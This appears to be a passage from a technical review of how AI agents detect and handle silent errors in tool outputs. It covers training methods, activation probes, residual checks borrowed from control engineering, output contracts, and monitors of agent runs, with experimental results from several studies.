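- Group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and rewards correct answers. The 452 training questions each appeared once with correct results and once with corrupted ones.

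Each cell below gives the change in accuracy with correct search results, then the change in the adoption rate with corrupted ones, both in percentage points. A successful method would keep the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
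| Supervised, with examples of resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference pairs | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only training on the preference pairs reduced adoption in all three models, and never by more than 5 points. Training on examples of resistance made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to adopt false answers, possibly because Qwen generated the example runs for all three models, so GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma were imitating another model's way of working. Reinforcement learning had little effect either way. A reward for correct answers can teach a model little about a question when the model doesn't know the fact and the search results don't contain it.

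Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each next word, did worse. Three versions of Gemma-4-12B trained this way, with 10%, 25% and 80% corrupted examples, had adoption rates of 80.6% to 82.2%, up from 79.1% before training. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

These training runs show that a modest set of good examples doesn't readily fix the problem. The runs were small, with a few hundred examples for most methods, so they don't establish what a large developer could achieve.

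### Training on explicit errors and noisy tools

Training has worked much better for explicit faults. The PALADIN method (Vuddanti et al., 2025) inserts execution errors into examples of tool use and trains agents to recover from them. Kraishan reports a recovery rate of 89.86% for agents trained this way, compared with 23.75% for untrained agents.

Agents are easier to train to handle faults that produce an error message. The message is recognisable in the text, and the right response is similar across tools, such as retrying after a timeout or finding an alternative if the tool no longer exists. Agents already notice most such messages, so training mainly has to teach the response. Silent faults have no common marker. The signs of a wrong account balance differ from those of a wrong date, so an agent that learns to catch one may still miss the other. Prompted agents also handle explicit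 faults better than silent ones. With the failure-aware prompt, the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested recovered from 81% of the explicit transient faults they encountered, but only about 28% of the silent ones.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents with both noisy tools and noisy users. Their method, NoisyAgent, uses reinforcement learning in simulated environments and adds noise to some of the agent's attempts at each task. In those attempts, tools return errors, truncated outputs, misleading information or unnecessary detail, and simulated users are vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant remarks.

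The agent attempts each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. As in ordinary group relative policy optimization, the training compares each attempt with others at the same task through its advantage,

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely in future. NoisyAgent computes μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts. With a shared average, an ordinary clean attempt would look good merely because the noisy ones failed more often.

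Training starts without noise. For each type of noise, the program tracks the difference between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts. Once the difference falls below 0.05, the program makes that noise more severe and applies it to more attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents on AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark with noisy users and tools. On its retail tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 31.1% of attempts before training, 37.7% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise, and 43.2% after NoisyAgent, so ordinary training accounted for more than half of the total improvement. Across six task areas and two model sizes, adding noise to training improved results by 1.3 to 7.0 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents also improved on standard benchmarks without added noise.

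The success rates combine all types of noise, so they do not measure how much better the agents became at rejecting false values. An agent could gain several points just by handling error messages and vague users better. One advantage of the method over training on search answers is that it corrupts only some tool outputs. A later call can therefore return a correct result, and an agent can learn that checking again helps.

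### Signals inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents its input as lists of numbers called activations. Yang and colleagues recorded the activations of three models after the code executor returned its first output and before the model wrote anything more. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to tell correct outputs from corrupted ones. They included only runs in which the model went on to accept the output, so every corrupted output in the comparison had misled the model.

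Their measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives each run a score s, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted run scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one:

AUROC = P(s_corrupted > s_correct)

The probes scored 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.997 for Qwen3-30B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B on problems not used to fit them. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

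The activations thus contain information that separates corrupted from correct outputs even when the model repeats the false number. This does not show that the model recognises the number as false, because a probe may pick up traces of the corruption without any comparison between the number and the correct result. The script that corrupted the outputs multiplied every number by a fixed factor, which can leave a sum with more decimal places than its terms. It also often reversed the sign, although several types of problem had only positive answers. The probes covered only the code executor, so they may not work for false search results or summaries.

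Yang and colleagues used steering to test whether the signal could change the models' behaviour. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations after corrupted outputs and after correct ones, then added α times this difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. A positive α pushes the activations towards their usual state after a corrupted output.

Steering helped Qwen3-30B slightly. At α = 0.25, the model repeated 45% of the corrupted results instead of 58% and solved 29% of the problems instead of 23%, with no loss of accuracy when the executor worked. At the same strength, Gemma-4-31B repeated 25% instead of 28%, but its accuracy fell from 17% to 7%. GPT-OSS-20B barely changed. A low repetition rate can mean that a model has stopped giving usable answers. At α = 1, Qwen3-30B repeated 3% of the corrupted results, but it solved only 2% of those problems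 and 10% of the problems with correct outputs.

Steering Gemma in the opposite direction, at α = −0.5, raised its accuracy with corrupted outputs from 17% to 36%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents suspicion. A probe can read information that the model doesn't use to choose its answer. The probes and the steering also used different layers, so other layers might work better.

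A developer with access to the model's activations could use a probe as an alarm without steering the model. The probe would still be limited to information in the model's context or learned in training, so it could not tell a correct stock count of 240 from a false one.

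## Comparing an output with what was expected

An agent can judge a stock count of 240 only if it has some idea of what the count should be. Control engineers use a model of the system to predict what a sensor should report, and they call the difference between the report and the prediction the residual. The residual should stay near zero as long as everything works. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and then deciding whether they are large enough to indicate a fault.

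### Residuals in the warehouse

For a reported value y and a predicted value m, the residual r and the alarm rule are

r = y − m,  alarm if |r| > τ

where τ is the threshold. Correct measurements scatter a little, so the threshold has to leave room for normal scatter, which engineers describe by its standard deviation σ. If the errors in the report and the prediction are independent, the residual has the standard deviation

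σᵣ = √(σ_y² + σ_m²)

A common threshold is three times this value. With normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors, a correct report then triggers an alarm in 0.27% of checks.

Suppose the API's count has a standard deviation of 3 crates, because some scans reach the database late, and the scale's count has a standard deviation of 4 crates. We treat the ledger as exact for now. The agent can compare the three sources in pairs.

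| Comparison | Standard deviation | Threshold | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API − ledger | √(3² + 0²) = 3 | 9 | 240 − 420 = −180 | Yes |
| API − scale | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 15 | 240 − 418 = −178 | Yes |
| Scale − ledger | √(4² + 0²) = 4 | 12 | 418 − 420 = −2 | No |

The first residual is 60 standard deviations from zero and the second about 36, so scatter cannot explain them.

An alarm means only that two values disagree. If 15 crates break and nobody records it, the scale correctly shows about 405, and its residual of −15 against the ledger triggers an alarm. The error is in the ledger, which the agent assumed was exact. Finding the faulty source is a separate step that uses the pattern of all the residuals.

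### Parity relations

The scale measures kilograms, yet it can check a count of crates because each crate weighs 20 kg. Engineers call this analytical redundancy: a known relation between different quantities does the work of a duplicate sensor. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, describe a system without noise by two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k)

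Here x is the true state at time k, u contains the known inputs, y contains the measurements, and the matrices A, B and C describe how they are related. A parity relation is a weighted combination of measurements and inputs that equals zero if nothing has failed. The simplest kind uses measurements from a single moment, with weights w that cancel the true state:

r = wᵀy, where wᵀC = 0

For the count and the weight, C is (1, 20), because each crate adds 1 to the count and 20 kg to the weight. The weights (1, −1/20) satisfy the condition and give r = 240 − 8,360/20 = −178. The true number of crates cancels out, so the check works at any stock level.

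A parity relation can also link measurements from different times. Stock changes only through deliveries and shipments, so each API reading should follow from the one before:

r(k) = y(k) − [y(k−1) + received(k) − shipped(k)]

Chow and colleagues call the expression in brackets a synthetic measurement, a calculated value that takes the place of a second sensor. The formula contains two API readings, so the standard deviation is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 crates and the threshold is about 13 crates.

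This check catches a frozen value but can miss a constant error. Suppose the database stopped receiving updates and the API returned 240 both yesterday and today, while 120 crates arrived and 200 left. The prediction is 240 + 120 − 200 = 160, and the residual of 80 exposes the frozen value. Now suppose the API always counts 180 crates too few, so it returned 320 yesterday instead of 500 and returns 240 today instead of 420. The prediction is 320 + 120 − 200 = 240, and the residual is zero. A constant error shows up only on the day it begins, because afterwards the prediction contains the same error as the report. The ledger catches both faults because its opening stock of 500 did not come from the API.

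### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the comparison of the API with the ledger, assuming the faulty API reads 10 crates too low on average.

| Threshold (crates) | False alarms per 10,000 correct readings | Share of faulty readings missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 455 | 9% |
| 9 | 27 | 37% |
| 12 | 0.6 | 75% |

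A reading of 240 triggers an alarm at all three thresholds, so the choice of threshold matters only for errors not much larger than the normal scatter. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. At a threshold of 9, an agent that makes 300 independent checks has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed error would do. If an alarm only makes the agent query the scale, frequent alarms are acceptable, but an alarm that halts every order should have a higher threshold. Errors within the task's tolerance need no alarm.

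### Small errors that persist

A series of residuals can be suspicious even if each one is below the threshold. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers statistical tests on innovations, the differences between new measurements and the predictions of a filter that tracks the system. A simple test of this kind is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. To detect readings that are too low, it computes

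S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + b(k) − κ),  alarm if S(k) > h

where b(k) is the number of crates by which the API falls below the ledger on day k. The allowance κ absorbs ordinary scatter, and the maximum stops good days from building up credit against later errors.

Suppose that from day 4 the API leaves out a side shelf with five crates. The allowance is 2 crates and the alarm limit h is 12.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
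|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall b | 1 | −2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

No shortfall reaches the single-reading threshold of 9, but the sum passes 12 on day 7, the fourth day of the fault. With normally distributed errors, CUSUM detects a shortfall of this size after about five readings on average, while the single threshold takes about eleven. CUSUM also causes fewer false alarms for low readings, about one in 1,100 correct readings compared with one in 740 for the single threshold.

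The method assumes that the prediction does not drift. If deliveries regularly contain one crate fewer than the ledger records, the sum of residuals will eventually trigger an alarm even though the API is correct. An agent that starts afresh with every order sees only one residual each time, so the program that runs it has to store the sum between orders.

### When the model of the system is inaccurate

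Suppose the crates have become damp and weigh 21 kg each instead of 20. A stock of 420 crates then weighs 8,820 kg, which the agent converts to 441 crates because it still assumes 20 kg per crate. The residual against the ledger is 21 crates, well above the threshold of 12, although the scale and the ledger are both right.

To design a robust parity relation, Chow and Willsky look for the one whose worst average squared residual across a range of plausible models, without a fault, is as small as possible. This is hard to compute, and the answer depends on the system's operating conditions. Chow and colleagues offer an easier method that works from a finite list of possible models. It uses a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, to rank the parity relations from most to least robust.

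Chow and colleagues point out that a less robust relation can be worth keeping if it reacts strongly to a particular failure. In the warehouse, the weight check depends on an uncertain crate weight, but it is the only check that can reveal stolen crates, because the API and the ledger both rely on records. It makes sense to keep the checks separate so that each can have its own threshold. Engineers did something similar for the sensors of the F-8, a test aircraft with computerised controls, by assessing the reliability of each source of information individually. In 1984, Chow and colleagues called this by far the most successful flight-tested use of analytical redundancy.

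### What an agent can use as its predictor

An engineer usually has equations for the aircraft or plant, but an agent has to build its prediction from its context, its tools and what the model learned in training. The next table lists some options for the warehouse.

| Predictor | Prediction | Alarm at 240? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation rule | 500 + 120 − 200 = 420 | Yes |
| Earlier output and a physical limit | 420 an hour ago, and the loading dock can move 60 crates an hour, so 360 to 480 | Yes |
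| Physical limit alone | The shelf holds 600 crates, so 0 to 600 | No |
| Rough estimate | A photo shows about 20 pallets with about 20 crates each, so 300 to 500 | Yes |
| The model's own knowledge | No specific number | No |

Conservation rules are the strictest, and they apply to much more than warehouses. An account balance should equal the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals, and the items on an invoice should add up to the total. A limit on how fast a value can change is often much tighter than a limit on the value itself, as the second and third rows show.

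A rough estimate catches large errors with little effort. Sun and colleagues note that a person can expect 120 × 131 to be around 10,000. The exact product is 15,720, so the estimate would show that a result of 1,572 is wrong, but would miss an error as small as 15,820.

The form of an answer can be enough to suggest that it is wrong, even when the agent doesn't yet know the correct answer. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and corrupted at most one tool output in each run. In one run, the tool returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Haiku wrote that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, factored the expression and submitted both 3 and 8.

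An expectation helps only if the agent compares the output with it. Without a checking step, Haiku solved 72.4% of the problems with a corrupted output and Sonnet solved 81.5%. When the program made them review their work before the final answer, both models solved every problem. With an optional verification tool, they solved between 79.3% and 84.6%. In 31 runs without a fault, the mandatory review led each model to distrust one correct output, but this changed no final answer.

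The scores were perfect partly because the test was easy. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi note that the models could work out the answers without the tool. The fault also affected only one call, and in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs the agent repeated the call and got the correct value.

### The model's surprise as a residual

Many tool outputs are text, so an agent cannot subtract a prediction from them. It can instead measure how improbable the output is. A language model assigns a probability P to any text x, given the context c that precedes it, and the surprisal per token (word or piece of a word) is

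surprisal(x | c) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | c)

where |x| is the number of tokens. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, scored each output twice with Qwen3-8B, once with only the tool's description as context and once with the whole conversation as well:

G = surprisal(x | description and conversation) − surprisal(x | description)

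The conversation normally makes a correct output easier to predict, and G was negative for all 53 correct outputs. An output that contradicts the conversation should have a higher G.

Xu and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks for an online shop, comparing each false output with the correct one at the same step. In one test, they replaced the customer's payment identifier with another in the same format. G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. In another, they changed an order's status, which the model could check only by interpreting the customer's words or the shop's rules. G rose in 26 of 46 cases, little better than chance.

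The model's surprise therefore depends on comparing the output with values already in the context, and it fails when there are none. A deployed agent cannot yet use it as an alarm, because Xu and colleagues measured the change from a known correct output, which a deployed agent does not have. The surprise also had little effect on the model's behaviour. In the 16 payment cases where the model was not already almost certain of its next action, its most likely action never changed.

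### Fixing the expectation before reading the output

If an agent forms its expectation after reading the output, the output can influence the expectation. Suppose the agent would have predicted m but, having seen y, moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards y. The residual becomes

r′ = (1 − λ)(y − m)

With the ledger's threshold of 9, an API reading that is 15 crates too low should trigger an alarm. If the agent first moves its estimate halfway toward that reading, the residual shrinks to 7.5 and does not trigger the alarm.

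In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much tool outputs affect an agent's answers. Their agent, based on Qwen3-VL-30B, answers questions about images using tools such as object detectors and text readers. They recorded its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 11.8% of calls and a correct answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In a smaller sample, wrong outputs overturned a correct earlier answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Liu and colleagues treat this figure as a rough estimate because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the sample.

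In a more controlled test, a tool report stated whether a visible object was in the picture. After a true report, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. After a false report that it was absent, the average was 0.142. An instruction to distrust reports that contradict the image raised the second figure to 0.461. The model had the image throughout, so a lack of evidence does not explain the low figure. The researchers used the earlier answers only for their analysis, and the agent never had to compare its new answer with the old one.

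One way to force such a comparison is to have the agent write down its expectation first. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests this for an agent's own planned actions. Before the agent changes anything, the paper's method, BlackSwan, makes it predict what the action will achieve and list specific ways in which that prediction could be wrong. The agent looks for evidence only after it has done this, and it must mark each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle yet. Oh and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to their hypotheses before they collect data.

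To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers varied two of its design choices with Qwen3.5-27B on difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Writing expectations down in advance helped most when they described possible errors. The agent solved 81.6% of the tasks when it fixed its suspicions in advance and 72.7% when it formed them while testing. When it looked for evidence in favour of its action instead, it solved 76.0% with conditions fixed in advance and 72.6% otherwise.

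This evidence is indirect, since the experiment tested mistaken actions rather than false tool outputs. With three of four models, the method solved 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. An equivalent check on a stock query would cost much less. Before the call, the agent would note that it expects about 420 crates, based on the ledger, and that it will investigate a difference of more than nine.

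Sun and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for calculators in 2024. The model would work out its own answer and then compare it with the tool's output in a separate call, so that it would not have to solve the problem and look for errors at the same time. They left testing the procedure to future work.

A separate model could also supply the prediction. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a world model forecasts how the environment will respond by describing the agent's next observation in a few sentences. For instance, it may predict that a cup will still be empty because nobody has turned on the sink. The agent receives this forecast to help it choose an action. A program could also save the forecast and compare it with the actual observation to produce a residual.

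An agent's success at tasks is a poor guide to how well it would predict tool and sensor outputs. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict observations in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Training on mismatched observations instead of the true ones lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8%, but the share of tasks solved at the first attempt differed by only 2.75%.

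### When the agent has little to go on

Corrupted readings are harder to detect when the prediction is imprecise. Suppose the agent has no ledger or scale and guesses that the warehouse holds 400 crates, with a standard deviation of 100. The residual's standard deviation is √(3² + 100²) ≈ 100, so the three-sigma threshold is about 300 crates. A reading of 240 gives a residual of −160, which does not trigger an alarm. A more precise API would not help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the guess.

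Agents often call tools for exactly the information they lack, so they may have no correct answer to compare with the output. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models. When the models answered with a corrupted calculation result, their reasoning usually contained the correct value, so they had a good prediction but failed to use it. When they answered with a false search result, their reasoning contained the correct answer in only 17.6% and 28.5% of runs, although it mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3%.

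A model's prediction can also be wrong when the tool is right. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 32,000 cases of models using tools on maths problems. In 40% to 60% of the cases with a wrong final answer, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. It is therefore risky to let the agent's own expectation settle a conflict, although these figures cover only failures and so do not show how often a model is right to overrule a tool.

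Models sometimes call tools for answers they could produce themselves. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that models often call a tool when their internal activations indicate that they don't need one, or fail to call one when they do. This mismatch can persist even when the internal signal is strong. If an agent uses a calculator for a sum it can do itself, comparing the output with its own answer is a fairly reliable check that takes little compute. To predict the stock of a particular warehouse, the agent needs a record or a measurement.

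## Automatic checks outside the model

The program that runs an agent's tools can test each output against fixed rules before the agent reads it. It applies the rules the same way to every call and doesn't rely on the model's attention. Programmers call such rules contracts. They include preconditions, which must hold before a call, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The table lists six checks that the warehouse could use.

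| Check | Rule | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and type | The response has a stock field with a whole number | An error page, a renamed field, "n/a" | Any whole number |
| Range | The count is between 0 and 600 | −5 or 4,200 | A wrong count that fits on the shelf |
| Freshness | The last update was less than an hour ago | Yesterday's count with yesterday's date | An old count that carries the time of the query |
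| Identity | The product code matches the one in the call | The count for a similar product | The right answer to a call with the wrong code |
| Total | The two halls add up to the reported total | An error in one of the three numbers | Errors that cancel out or affect both sides equally |
| Read-back | A new order appears in the database with the right product, quantity and customer | A lost or half-written order | A complete order for a quantity nobody needs |

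The false count of 240 passes the checks on shape, range and identity. The freshness check catches it only if the response includes the time of the database's last update. The total check helps only if the figures for the two halls come from a system that still works.

### Shape, range and identity

A shape check needs a description of what the tool should return, which most tools lack. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 1,856 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. All of them include descriptions of their inputs, but only 234 (12.6%) include descriptions of their outputs.

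Some checks need rules that a developer has to write or derive from earlier runs. *Contract2Tool* (2026) infers contracts from documentation and recorded runs. Agents succeeded at 98% of tasks with the inferred contracts and 99% with reference contracts, but the program used the contracts only to determine which tools the agent could see, not to check outputs. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) checked outputs with rules learned from fault-free runs, such as "the price is positive". These rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of correct outputs. In a later test with independently designed faults, they caught only 22% of the errors hidden inside plausible text.

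Even a complete description of the output would not expose the e-commerce errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, because they all fit the tool's format. When the error was a category that was too broad or too narrow, agents completed the task only 18% as often as with the correct category.

An identity check does not catch an error made before the request. Suppose a search tool returns the code of a similar product, and the agent uses that code in every later call. Each response then matches its request but describes the wrong product.

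Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate: Contract-Grounded and Verified Tool Execution for LLMs*, combine several of these checks. Their system shares only its name with the ToolGate for image questions. It keeps a list S of trusted facts, and each tool has a precondition P and a postcondition Q. After a call returns the output r, the program updates the list as follows:

Sₖ₊₁ = Update(Sₖ, r) if r satisfies Q, otherwise Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ

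The program discards any output that fails a check and keeps it out of the agent's later reasoning. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with realistic tools, the program rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran and 11.8% after they returned. More than half of the rejected outputs (6.3% of all calls) were empty. GPT-5.2's average success rate fell from 57.0% to 46.2% without the postconditions (checks after the call) and to 52.5% without the preconditions (checks before it). The rejection rates don't show how many of the discarded outputs were correct.

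### Freshness and relevance

A freshness check compares the age of a value with a limit T:

time now − time of last update ≤ T

The age limit for data depends on how quickly the quantity changes. A one-hour limit may suit a stock count, while a population figure can be a year old.

General-purpose protections rarely include such a check. Mazumder and Lia tested three on Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of their five agents. The first repeated failed calls, the second handled unexpected formats, and the third filtered out hidden instructions. The table gives the number of scenarios passed out of ten.

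| Fault | No protection | Retry | Format handling | Instruction filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stale value | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory values | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

With ten scenarios per fault, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Retries clearly solved the timeouts, and the combination helped with empty results. Nothing helped much with stale, inconsistent or irrelevant outputs, because none of the protections checks a date, compares two calls or tests whether an output answers the question. Mazumder and Lia conclude that these faults need specific checks for recency, consistency and relevance.

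### Totals and database queries

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, measured both kinds of mistake a check can make, accepting a wrong result and rejecting a correct one. Lee's agent uses a small 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries that answer business questions. After each query, a program checks that the query applied the required filters and time period, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible.

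The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But of the answers that passed them, 14 of 86 were wrong in the development data and 8 of 24 in the validation data. An answer that passes is therefore more likely to be right, but far from certain. The checks before and after the query use the same definitions of business terms, so if the definition of revenue is wrong, both accept a wrong figure. Checks that add up numbers have a similar problem when every number comes from one faulty database.

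### Reading a record back

When an agent uses a tool to change something, the tool's response can be wrong about whether the change happened. For example, a call to message a customer might time out after the server has sent the message. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer gets the message twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, test a program that reads the record before it allows a retry. For an invoice, the postcondition C is

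C = (row exists) ∧ (invoice number matches) ∧ (amount matches)

where ∧ means "and". Checking only that the row exists would miss a row with no amount. The program reaches one of three verdicts. If C is true, it reports success. If C is false, it repeats the call once, with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. If the verdict is unknown, it waits and reads again. The third verdict matters because many databases show a change only after a delay, so an early reading can make a successful write look like a failure.

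Gemini Flash-Lite performed two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per condition. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% for customers and from 76% to 20% for invoices. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Success on the invoice task was already 96%, because a duplicate write did not usually corrupt the final record.

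The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the ordinary agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A separate test gives a better idea of what helped. The safest part of the method was reading the record to find out whether the action had already happened. Doing this without ever retrying raised success from about 58% to 80%, while reading and then retrying raised it to 72%.

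A read-back can only compare the record with what the agent meant to write. If a false stock count leads the agent to buy 60 crates the warehouse does not need, the purchase order matches the agent's request and passes the check.

### A monitor that learns from healthy runs

All these checks depend on someone knowing what to test. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) also tests a statistical monitor that learns what normal runs look like and needs no examples of failure.

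At each step t, a program records a list of measurements xₜ. They include a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as which tool the agent called and how long it took. An echo state network, a neural network with fixed random internal connections, turns the history into a state hₜ. Training fits only the output weights A, which predict the next step:

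x̂ₜ₊₁ = A[hₜ; xₜ; 1]

The monitor compares the prediction with what happens. For each measurement d, it divides the error by σ_d, the usual size of that error in healthy runs, and it takes the largest squared value:

qₜ = max over d of ((x̂ₜ,d − xₜ,d) / σ_d)²

The monitor averages qₜ over several networks, standardizes the result and applies CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test for small errors that persist. It keeps separate sums for the text, uncertainty and action measurements, and raises an alarm when the largest exceeds a threshold set on healthy runs. Training takes 1.7 seconds, and scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model.

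The residual in this method measures how unusual the run is. The monitor may therefore miss a false value that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, and it can raise many alarms after a harmless change of model. Dubey trained the monitor on runs of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with matching tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Training it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A developer therefore has to collect new healthy runs for each deployment, and again when the tools, response times or randomness of the model's output change.

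The monitor also detected some faults much better than others. It caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in a loop, depending on the set of runs, but only 0% to 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. Dubey then added measurements of the content itself, such as how closely a result relates to the query. In a pooled test of 313 runs with corrupted content, this raised detection from 27% to 58%.

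### Fixed checks on the same runs

Dubey compared the monitor with fixed checks that need no training. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool outputs the agent received. Another checks whether the agent made every call the task requires. A third tests whether each output has a shape that its tool can return.

The next table compares the two approaches on the same runs. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and the normal setting was 0.2.

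| | Fixed checks | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% (96% with the check for required calls) | 54% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% (96% with the check for required calls) | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |

At the normal setting, the two caught similar shares of failures, so the main advantage of the fixed checks is that they raised no false alarms. With zero alarms in 63 healthy runs, the true rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Dubey also wrote the checks after looking at failures from the normal setting, which could make the results too favourable. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the check for required calls, and raised no alarm in 64 healthy runs.

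These percentages do not measure how often the checks detect corrupted tool outputs, because the most common failure was the agent's own bad arithmetic. In the new runs, the checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight cases of invented content. Recomputing a total cannot reveal a false input, because the program uses the same false number the agent received.

The shape check is more relevant because it tests the tool outputs directly. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of the runs into which Dubey had injected corrupted content. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, it raised the alarm within one step of the fault's start. The corrupted outputs it missed had a shape the tool could return.

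These experiments mostly used small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), plus Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many of the tasks used mock tools. Stronger models probably make fewer arithmetic errors, so the total check would have fewer to catch. The shape check depends more on the tool and the kind of corruption than on the agent's ability, so its results may carry over better to stronger models, but not to tools with less regular outputs.

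### A language model as the checker

A developer can also have a second language model review each step. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of the faults and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted content in the same runs.

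This weakness also affected an arrangement in which the monitor decides when to call the judge. In Dubey's first simulation, which used a judge that detects 90% of faults, the arrangement kept 82% of the detections from judging every step, with about 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured error rates, it kept 43%.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a similar weakness for wrong inputs to tools. One well-formed but wrong input raised the agents' error rate by 22.0 percentage points, as measured by a program that had the correct tool results. Language model judges detected only a fraction of that increase. A judge that reads the same record as the agent often lacks the same information the agent lacks.

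### Checks in daily operation

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with 4,286 software tests and 827 rule-based checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that the automatic indicators had missed at first. In one, the system stored an error page instead of content, and the model sent the user an invented analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". A shape check on the stored content could have caught the page before the model read it.

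Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks had prevented none of them, but that 87% could no longer recur after Wu added rules for them. The first figure understates how well the checks work, because Wu selected incidents that had escaped automatic detection, which excluded errors the checks had stopped. Still, people reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures, which suggests that human review remains necessary even with many checks.

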